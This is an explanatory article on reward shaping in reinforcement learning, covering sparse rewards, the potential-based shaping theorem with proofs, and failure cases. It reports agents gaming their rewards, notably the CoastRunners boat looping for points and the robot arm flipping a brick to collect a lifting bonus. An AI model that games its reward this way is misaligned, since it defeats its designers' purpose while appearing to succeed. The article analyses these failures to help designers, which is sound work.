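# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: effects on the safety of trained policies and the reliability of training

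## How an agent learns from rewards, and why designers add more of them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. Engineers have used this method for games, robots, driving, computer security and, more recently, training coding assistants. Designers have to write the scoring rule, and a rule that rewards only reaching the goal often gives the program too little to learn from. Reward shaping adds hand-designed rewards so that the program learns the task sooner. These rewards also change what the program is optimising, which affects both how safely the trained program behaves and how reliable training is.

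### States, actions and returns

The learning program is the *agent*; everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state* (the position and speed of a robot, say), the agent picks an *action*, and it receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, such as one game or one drive. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards step by step:

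G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. With γ = 0.9 it adds less than 0.00003, so the agent has almost no reason to work towards it. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards when the agent follows a particular policy.

The agent often sees only part of the state, which is called *partial observability*. In the video game Dota 2, a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A program that defends a computer network may not see which machines the attacker already controls.

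A *training run* is one training of an agent from scratch. Chance affects the starting values of the neural network, the actions the agent tries, and the events in the environment. The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and changing it gives a new run of the same experiment. Two training algorithms recur in the cases that follow. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return that will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

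### The exploration problem

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor, and the only reward, worth 1, is at the right end, n steps away. An untrained agent has no reason to prefer a direction, so it steps left or right with equal probability. If it steps into the left wall, it stays where it is. On average, it first reaches the reward after n(n + 1) steps, which is 110 steps for a corridor of length 10 and 10,100 for one of length 100. Until then, every reward is zero, so the agent has no evidence that any policy is better than another.

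That growth is still manageable, but it becomes exponential if any step to the left sends the agent back to the start. The agent then needs n correct steps in a row, which takes a coin-flipping agent 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. This is 2,046 steps for length 10, about two million for length 20, and a 31-digit number for length 100. Many practical tasks are more like this second corridor, because one mistake, such as a robot falling over, undoes the progress before it. Better exploration helps, but even the best general-purpose method must in the worst case visit every state at least once, as Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*.

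The corridor has a *sparse reward*, one that the agent receives only in a few situations, such as when it reaches the goal. A *dense reward* arrives on most steps and usually combines several bonuses and penalties. A designer who adds 0.1 for each step to the right and subtracts 0.1 for each step to the left has shaped the corridor's reward, and the agent can learn from its first move.

How much a sparse reward hinders learning depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds before training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this directly by giving video-generating models a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 otherwise. A thousand training steps raised the success rate on mazes from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent, while the rate on the puzzle FlowFree rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent.

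A reward can be sparse because very few actions earn it, or because it comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two in a mathematical model of an agent that learns to reach a target. Let d be the distance by which the untrained agent misses, measured in units of an effective target size that grows with the target's width and with the randomness of the agent's movements. For large d, the training time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d², so an agent that initially misses by five units needs about a thousand times as long as one that misses by three. The number of time steps in an episode had no such effect. The agent first learned to hit the target and later straightened its path. The model is deliberately simple, with separate learned parameters for every time step and a target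 that never reacts, so spatial sparsity may not matter more than temporal sparsity in a game of thousands of moves. The model suggests that a shaping reward should help most far from the goal, where the original reward is flat.

### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces shaping with hand-delivered rewards to a day in 1943, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball with its beak. Skinner first used the term in print in 1951, in the article "How to Teach Animals". One of his examples was teaching a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the wall, gives the dog food whenever its head rises above the line, and then moves to a higher line.

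Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, applied shaping to simulated and real robots. They connected the robots to a learning system called Alecsys and used reinforcement learning to train behaviours they had chosen in advance. Training went best when both the agent's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the target behaviour. In their 1998 book, also titled *Robot shaping*, they credit the term to experimental psychology, where it means training animals incrementally.

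In Skinner's example, the trainer stops rewarding the dog for reaching a lower line once the dog has passed it. In reinforcement learning, designers more often fix the bonuses before training, and the agent keeps collecting them until training ends, so they become part of what it optimises. Some methods adjust the added reward during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of these adaptive methods and lists the relation between the speed of adjustment and the stability of learning as an unresolved question.

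### What shaping buys

The case for shaping rests largely on practice, and OpenAI's Dota 2 agents are a prominent example. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. The agent makes about 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes. If it were rewarded only for the final result, it would have to learn from that result alone which of those decisions were good. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the reward used instead. At the start of the project, the researchers listed events that human players generally consider good or bad and weighted each one based on their own knowledge of the game.

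Winning earned 5 points, each unit of gold earned 0.006, and the death of one's own character subtracted 1. Killing an enemy character carried a weight of −0.6 because a kill also yields gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, and the designers thought the total was too high. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks was nominally worth 6, more than winning. However, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for the result by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so after half an hour the barracks earned about 1.3. Without this reduction, the greater rewards available late in the game would have dominated learning. The designers modelled the scheme loosely on potential-based shaping, which has a mathematical guarantee, but noted that the guarantee did not cover their version.

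The resulting system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions two games to nil in April 2019. In a small side experiment, the team trained an agent with a sparse reward, based only on wins and losses. To their surprise, it learned to play competently, reaching a skill rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. It needed far more experience to reach that level than the agent with the shaped reward. The comparison is imperfect because the designers also lengthened the period over which the sparse-reward agent counted future rewards, from three minutes to an hour. Still, it suggests that shaping greatly reduced the training needed, and that an agent could learn from the sparse reward alone, but more slowly.

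A much smaller experiment in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation, using either a dense or a sparse reward. The dense reward scored the direction and size of each move. The sparse reward gave −1 per step and 100 for reaching the target. Over five seeds, the agent learned faster with the dense reward but reached the same performance with the sparse one by the end of training.

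Why should extra rewards save experience, and when? Gupta and colleagues give a partial answer in the form of a proof. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores systematically by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions. To this they add a designer's rough guess Ṽ(s) at the value V*(s) of each state under the best policy, and they assume that the guess is off by no more than a factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

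The modified algorithm scales the exploration bonus by the guess, so the agent spends less effort on states with low guessed values. It also caps its value estimates at βṼ(s). Once the estimate for an action falls below the value of the best alternative, the agent stops taking that action and never again visits states it can reach only through that action. Gupta and colleagues prove that the main term in their bound on the agent's *regret*, its total shortfall in reward compared with the best policy, then depends on the number of remaining states rather than the number in the whole task, as it does for ordinary UCBVI.

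In their simulations of a corridor with the agent in the middle and the goal at the left, a good guess sped up learning greatly by letting the agent ignore most of the right-hand side. The speedup was much smaller when the agent and the goal were at opposite ends, because all the unexplored squares lay toward the goal anyway. On an open grid, only very poor guesses did much harm. Poor guesses slowed learning considerably in corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal.

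In the setting the theorem covers, the guess only guides exploration, and the task's original reward still determines which policy is best. Gupta and colleagues observe that most applications instead use hand-made rewards that may be biased. Their result therefore explains how the kind of shaping used in Dota 2 can speed up training, but it does not guarantee that the agent learns the policy the designer intended.

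### What can go wrong

*Incremental Robot Shaping*, by Urzelai, Floreano, Dorigo and Colombetti, distinguishes two explanations for a trained robot's misbehavior: the robot has not learned what its trainers taught it, or it has learned correctly but they taught it the wrong thing. The same distinction applies to any shaped reward, although chance complicates it.

A reward teaches the wrong thing when the best policy under it is a bad one. Suppose the designer of the gentle corridor, with length 10, adds 0.1 for every step to the right but forgets the penalty for stepping left. Episodes end at the goal or after 200 steps, without discounting. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 2 points, while one that paces back and forth until time runs out collects about 10. The *true reward* independently measures what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the one used in training.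 Here, pacing earns more proxy reward than walking to the goal, which is what the designer wants. A better algorithm or a longer run would only make the agent more certain to pace, so the designer has to change the reward.

Training can also stop at a poor policy even though a good one would score higher on the same reward. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, reports what looks like a case of this in a small grid world. Under one of the algorithms tested, adding a reward based on a potential function made learning unstable, and the agent fell back on the safest behaviour, which earned nothing. In the standard setting, this form of shaping does not change which policies are best, so the fault probably lay in the learning process. A different shaping reward improved both safety and task performance. A designer who already has a decent policy can check for this problem by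 scoring that policy and the trained one with the training reward. If the existing policy scores higher, training has stalled.

Training runs that share the same reward and algorithm, and differ only in their random seed, can produce different results. *Training reliability* covers this variation, along with how steadily performance improves within a run. To measure it, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained 25 agents for each set-up in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They point out that close agreement between runs also saves money, since a developer needs fewer runs to find a good agent. Such repetition is rare at the largest scale. OpenAI Five came from a single run that lasted ten months. Berner and colleagues trained one more agent from scratch for two months under the final settings, and it won over 98 per cent of its games against the original. Because the two runs differed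 in their conditions as well as their seed, comparing them gives little idea of how much either result depended on luck.

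## The circling bicycle and the theorem on potential-based shaping

The best-known mistake in reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which describes an agent trained to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The first bonus for riding towards the goal taught the agent to ride in circles. A theorem published a year later explains the failure and describes a form of bonus that avoids it. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and later researchers have found several ways in which designers can break them by accident.

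### The bicycle experiment

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing half of the work. At every time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. The 40 agents fell an average of about 500 times each before learning to balance.

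That sparse signal was enough because a beginner falls constantly. A goal about a kilometre away doesn't provide such steady feedback, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress toward it.

In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, course slides).

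On each lap, the rider collects the bonus while heading towards the goal and receives no penalty while heading away from it. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained, a lap with a radius of 30 metres gives the same bonus as 60 metres of real progress, and 17 laps give more than riding the whole kilometre to the goal. Circling gives only about a third as much bonus per metre as riding straight, but the rider can keep collecting it indefinitely. Whether circling yields more total reward than reaching the goal therefore depends on the discount factor and the size of the reward at the goal.

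A task with two states shows the same trap in exact numbers. The agent starts in state A, from which it can move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal, which is worth 4 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight to the goal takes two moves and returns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while moving between A and B for ever returns nothing. Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each move from A to B, since that move is progress. Finishing is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Looping earns the bonus on every other move:

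1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The agent now does better by never finishing. Raising the value of the goal from 4 to 5 would fix this case, because finishing would then return 5.5. That fix fails without discounting. Klassen's slides show a chain of four states leading to a goal with a reward of 100, where each move gives a reward of −1 and each forward move adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so by repeating them the agent can collect more than any finite reward at the goal.

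### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. The potential can be any function of the state, though a useful one is higher in more promising states. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

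F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer adds F to the original reward on every move. Ng and colleagues proved that the combined reward has exactly the same best policies as the original, whatever the potential and however the environment responds to actions.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.) Take any episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

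[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Every potential between the first and the last state cancels in this way, which is why mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first part shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to make the first part zero by giving every final state a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

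In the two-state task, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0. Moving from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9, and moving back gives −1. Shaping also subtracts 1 from the reward for moving from B to the goal, reducing it from 4 to 3.

| Reward used in training | A to B | B to A | B to goal | Return from endless looping | Return from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
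| Bonus of 1 for A to B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5.26 | 4.6 |
| Potential-based | 0.9 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3.6 |

The agent earns 0.9 on the way out and loses 0.9 × 1 on the way back, so the shaping rewards from the loop cancel. The return for finishing is unchanged because the potential of the starting state, Φ(A), is zero.

The cancellation happens within each episode, so the result applies to more than average returns. From a fixed starting state, every episode's return shifts by the same constant, and so does the average of the worst 5 per cent. A designer who ranks policies by their worst episodes therefore gets the same ranking from the original and the shaped returns. The argument does not depend on what the agent observes, so it also covers agents that observe only part of the state.

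Klassen presents another proof, which looks at single decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best that can follow:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

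Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

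An earlier version of the result came from operations research. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit it to Porteus (1975) and credit Ng and colleagues with adding a partial converse.

### What the converse claims

The converse is the "necessity" half of the theorem. Ng and colleagues showed that for any bonus without the potential-based form, there is at least one task, with its own dynamics and original reward, in which a policy that is worse under the original reward scores best once the bonus is added. A designer who can assume nothing about the task therefore cannot rule out that such a bonus will lead to a worse policy, though it may be harmless in many tasks.

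In the two-state task, where the goal is worth 4, a bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B is not potential-based, but finishing still returns 4.1 and looping only about 2.63. Finishing remains the best policy for any bonus below about 0.84. If the goal is worth only 2, the same bonus of 0.5 makes looping better, because finishing then returns 2.3. A designer who knows these numbers can check such a bonus, but without them only the potential-based form makes it certain that the best policy is unchanged.

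Designers usually know part of how the environment works. They may know that a robot moves on a grid, one square at a time, without knowing where the walls are. The original converse does not cover this case, because it assumes that any state might lead directly to any other. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still the only additive bonus with a general guarantee under many kinds of partial knowledge. Their result holds if, wherever a state may lead to two different next states, the agent might be able to choose between them with different actions.

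### How episodes end, and adding a constant

The proof requires the potential to be zero in every final state. Suppose the agent in the two-state task can also leave from A through a side exit, which ends the episode and gives no reward. If the designer gives that exit a potential of 5, the agent receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for taking it, more than the 3.6 for finishing. Because the episode has ended, no later move cancels the 4.5. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the condition to work by Marek Grześ in 2017 and stress that it also applies when a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

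Cut-offs are easy to overlook because the task does not define them as endings. Suppose Φ(B) is 10 and the program stops every episode after three moves. If an agent goes from A to B, back to A and to B again, the episode ends before it receives the penalty for leaving B a second time. Its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, while finishing still returns 3.6. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes the gain.

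The same reasoning settles when a designer can safely add a constant c to every reward. Over an episode of T steps, the constant adds

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. This depends only on the length of the episode. If every episode has the same length, or if none ever ends, all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If the policy can change the length, the constant pays the agent for making episodes longer or shorter. In the original two-state task, adding 1 to every reward raises the return from finishing to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but endless looping now returns 10. Subtracting 5 from every reward has the opposite effect when the side exit is available. Finishing returns −5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −5.9, and leaving at once returns only −5, so the best policy is to give up immediately.

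As Müller and Kudenko point out, adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. In a task that ends, this breaks the rule that final states must have zero potential, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy no longer holds. Even when the shift does not change the best policy, it can affect training. A positive constant raises the true value of every state, so the agent's initial estimates become too low. A negative constant makes them too high, which encourages the agent to try new actions. Researchers have since tested such shifts in network defence.

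### A potential works like a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how a potential affects learning. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, the estimated return for each action in each state. Wiewiora compares two learners that keep such a table. The first receives potential-based rewards. The second receives only the original reward, but its initial Q-values are higher than the first learner's by Φ(s) in each state s.

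After each move, a learner corrects the Q-value of the action it took by a fraction of its error, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. For the learner with shaping, the reward includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For the other learner, the estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and the old estimate is higher by Φ(s), which adds the same amount to the error. Both make the same correction, so after any shared sequence of experiences their tables still differ only by Φ. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the two learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. They do this when they always take the action with the highest estimate, and also under the most common ways of mixing in random actions.

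In this setting, the potential is a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends putting the potential into the table at the start and leaving the rewards alone. Setting a separate starting value for each state is difficult with neural networks, so designers still use the shaping reward for them.

A poorly chosen potential acts as a bad first guess and can bring back the exploration problem that shaping was meant to solve. Wiewiora points to earlier results on tasks in which the agent has to find a goal. If all the initial estimates are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because each action turns out worse than estimated and the agent moves on to an untried one.

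The natural quantity for Φ to estimate is V*(s), the value of s under the best policy. If Φ = V*, every best action in a deterministic task earns a shaped reward of zero, and every other action earns less. In the two-state task, V*(A) = 3.6 and V*(B) = 4. Both moves on the direct route then earn 0 and turning back earns −0.76, so the agent could learn the task from immediate rewards alone.

Designers do not know V* in advance, but they can often approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did so on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal covers roughly 0.8 squares per step, so it needs about the distance divided by 0.8 more steps, and the potential is minus that number. In another version, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before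 going to the goal. With n flags collected and an estimated t steps to the goal, the potential is −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, which rises by the same amount with each flag.

Even a perfect potential does not ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko set Φ = V* on a 25-by-25 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, and varied only the initial Q-values. When these were all 1 or all −1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. Starting at 0 gave fast progress but unsteady results, because the agent could not tell a good action from one it had never tried. Starting only 0.01 away from zero solved that problem.

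The agent's first update explains this. When all actions start with the same value Q₀, trying an action raises its estimated value only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. If Q₀ is too high, even the best action's estimate falls after the first try, so the agent has to test every action. The agent can keep repeating a poor action if Q₀ is too low, because trying that action raises its estimate above the others.

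A related problem is that discounting can make the shaping reward negative even when the agent moves in the right direction. With a positive potential, staying in place gives a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)Φ(s), so a small increase in potential may still leave the reward negative. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, this happens for any increase below about 0.5. Later rewards make up for this, so the best policy stays the same, but an agent early in training has not seen them yet.

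Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, chosen to cancel the mismatch with the initial Q-values and the ordinary reward per step. But final states must keep a potential of zero, so the correction can attach a large bonus or penalty to every ending, good or bad. The agent may then hurry towards any ending it knows or avoid all endings, including the goal.

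### Potentials that change during training

Ng and colleagues assumed a fixed potential. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward subtracts the potential that the state had on arrival, even if it has since changed, so the sum still telescopes. Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold in this case, because no single starting table can reproduce the effect of a potential that keeps changing.

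This extension makes it possible to learn the potential while the agent trains. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, take it from a vision-language model, a model that processes both images and text. The model receives a written description of the goal and pairs of images from the agent's earlier attempts, and picks the image that looks closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score r(s) from these choices, and the potential is

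Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s))

in ordinary states and zero in final ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since the goal is worth 1 and no potential exceeds 0.9, reaching the goal always keeps a positive reward. Whenever the network changes, the program recalculates the shaping rewards of the stored moves from which the agent is still learning.

An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses such a score directly as the reward, so a systematic error in the model's scores becomes part of what the agent is trained to maximize. If the score is used as a potential instead, the same error can slow learning but cannot change which policies are best. Müller and Kudenko therefore chose small, cheap models that score less accurately, and still found faster learning in two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen.

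### Advice that is not a potential

People often find it easier to say which actions they like than to assign a number to every state. On a grid with the goal at the bottom right, the obvious advice is to give a bonus for every move right or down. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a scheme that was supposed to turn any such advice into a safe potential. While the agent learns the task, a second learner builds up a potential Φ(s, a) for each state-action pair so that the shaping reward comes to match the advice.

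In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in the proof. A potential that depends on the action lowers the Q-values in a state by different amounts, so it can change which action looks best. The agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions to recover the right choice. The 2015 scheme added back the potential's initial value, which was zero, instead of its current value. In effect, once the second learner had finished learning, the agent was receiving the raw advice as an ordinary bonus.

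The original experiments had used only good advice, which hid the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of 1 for moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the agents with the 2015 scheme failed to converge on the shortest route. Starting with more random exploration did not help. Adding back the current potential did, but agents with this correction and good advice learned more slowly than agents with no advice. The potential kept falling as the second learner took in the advice, so the agent added back a lower value than it had used for shaping earlier. The difference counted against the actions that the adviser recommended.

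Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns the value of the advice separately, uses it to help choose actions at first, and reduces its influence to zero over a set number of episodes. In their tests, PIES sped up learning with good advice and still led to the best policy with bad advice. However, they had tuned the schedule to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, its influence reached zero after 5 episodes when the advice was bad and after 50 when it was good. A developer who does not know how good the advice is cannot tune the schedule this way.

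A larger test by Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, was less favourable. They used the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. That bonus can distort the agent's behaviour, and several methods are designed to prevent this. None of the existing methods they tested did better than the unmodified bonus.

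One of these methods adds the bonus during the episode and cancels it all with a penalty on the last step. Because of discounting, the penalty has to grow with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, cancelling bonuses with a discounted total of 1 takes a final penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored a point in the game, although this part of the test used single runs. Cancelling each bonus one step later worked better but still did significantly worse than the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, but its scores dropped as the influence of the bonus approached zero halfway through training.

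Forbes and colleagues propose a method that adjusts the bonus only when it would change which actions the agent prefers. The method estimates separately how much original reward and how much bonus each action will bring. If an action is worse than the current policy by the original reward but looks at least as good once the bonus is included, the method lowers the bonus just enough to make the action look worse again. It raises the bonus in the opposite case. The agent can keep receiving bonuses until the end of training, and unlike in potential-based shaping, their total may depend on what the agent does. Over 20 runs, a version that phased in these corrections gradually scored significantly higher than the plain bonus.

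This is consistent with the converse proved by Ng and colleagues, which concerns a bonus that a designer fixes without knowing the task. The new method keeps adjusting the bonus using what the agent has learned about the task, so its guarantee depends on how good that knowledge is. The proof assumes accurate estimates and a training algorithm that does not settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it. Estimates are poor early in training, which is why the most successful version started without the corrections.

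### Where the guarantee stops

All these guarantees compare the shaped reward with the original one, so any faults in the original reward remain. If a delivery robot earns 1 for arriving and loses nothing for knocking people over, the best policy may involve knocking people over, and no potential will change that. Potential-based shaping prevents *reward hacking*, or scoring well while defeating the designer's purpose, only when it comes from the added bonus. The theorem also does not cover the agent's behaviour while it is learning. A potential changes which states the agent explores, and some of them may be dangerous.

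Training also rarely reaches the best policy. Two rewards with the same best policy can still produce different policies when the training budget runs out. The failed training in *RECREG* may be an example. With a fixed budget, slower learning can lead to a worse final policy, and a misleading potential could leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have learned without shaping. Müller and Kudenko argue in their 2026 paper that inaccurate judgements from the vision-language model only reduce the gain in speed and do not risk a worse policy, but this is true only of the policy the agent would eventually reach.

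Training software can also break the conditions. Bahrpeyma examines when guarantees of optimality still hold under common features of modern training, including stored past experience and reward normalisation, which automatically rescales rewards during training. In the two-state task, the agent receives 0.9 for arriving at B and −1 for going back. If the program begins to halve all rewards while the agent is in B, going back gives only −0.5, and that lap of the loop yields a net gain of 0.45. The gain disappears once the scale stops changing. A stored move causes a similar mismatch if its shaping reward comes from an outdated potential, so Müller and Kudenko recalculate theirs after every update.

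## Games and simulations in which the agent earned the reward and missed the task

The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the added bonus, so it does not help when the original reward is wrong. A circling bicycle and a circling boat look much the same, so researchers have to check, for each failure, whether the fault lay in an added shaping term or in the original reward.

### The boat race

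OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, so they used it as the reward.

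The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

DeepMind (2020), in a blog post on such failures, blames poorly designed shaping, saying that the reward for hitting targets was a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The targets do work like a shaping reward, since they lie along the route and lead a player towards the finish, but the agent received no separate reward for finishing. If the designers had turned the target points into a potential and changed nothing else, every policy would have had the same expected return,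 and the agent would have had nothing to learn. They would first have had to add a reward for finishing the race. The main objective was therefore at fault, whereas in the bicycle task the goal was sound and the added bonus caused the failure.

OpenAI suggested letting agents imitate human players, asking people to rate the agents' attempts, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Its post also noted that the last approach could be unsafe, because an agent that has learned from racing games that leaving the road brings little penalty might apply that lesson where leaving the road is dangerous.

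### Block stacking

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. None of the agents rewarded only for stacked bricks learned the task, because random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack.

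The researchers therefore added rewards for the earlier stages. The agent received 0.125 per step when its fingers were close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. With the grasping reward alone, agents slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for reaching sped this up, but the agents still did not learn to stack. They learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

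Popov and colleagues ran into three failures before settling on this design. Some agents learned a grip that was no use for stacking, because the reaching and grasping rewards did not depend on how the agent held the brick. Others held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In another test, an agent flipped the brick over because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. Krakovna, who co-wrote DeepMind's post, explained in a comment that the grasping reward was a fixed amount, given whenever the brick's bottom face was above 3 centimetres. Turning the brick upside down raised that face far enough without any lifting.

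The main reward, for stacked bricks, was correct throughout, so these were faults of shaping, though not all of the same kind. Flipping the brick earned a bonus that the designers had meant for something else. Refusing to let go looks more like stalled training, at least with the published weights. If the agent went ten steps without a reward while stacking, it would give up 2.5 points, then gain an extra 0.75 on every later step and be ahead after four of those steps. Stacking was the better policy under the reward, but an agent that had never completed a stack had no evidence of this.

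Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to flip the brick. The agent would have received the bonus once for raising the bottom face and lost it when the face came down, instead of collecting it on every step.

Popov and colleagues also trained agents without shaping. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by a controller that could already do the task. Agents that began close to the goal often reached it by chance, so they could learn from the reward for stacked bricks alone. Every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps. However, this method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already stack bricks.

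### Nine faulty rewards compared

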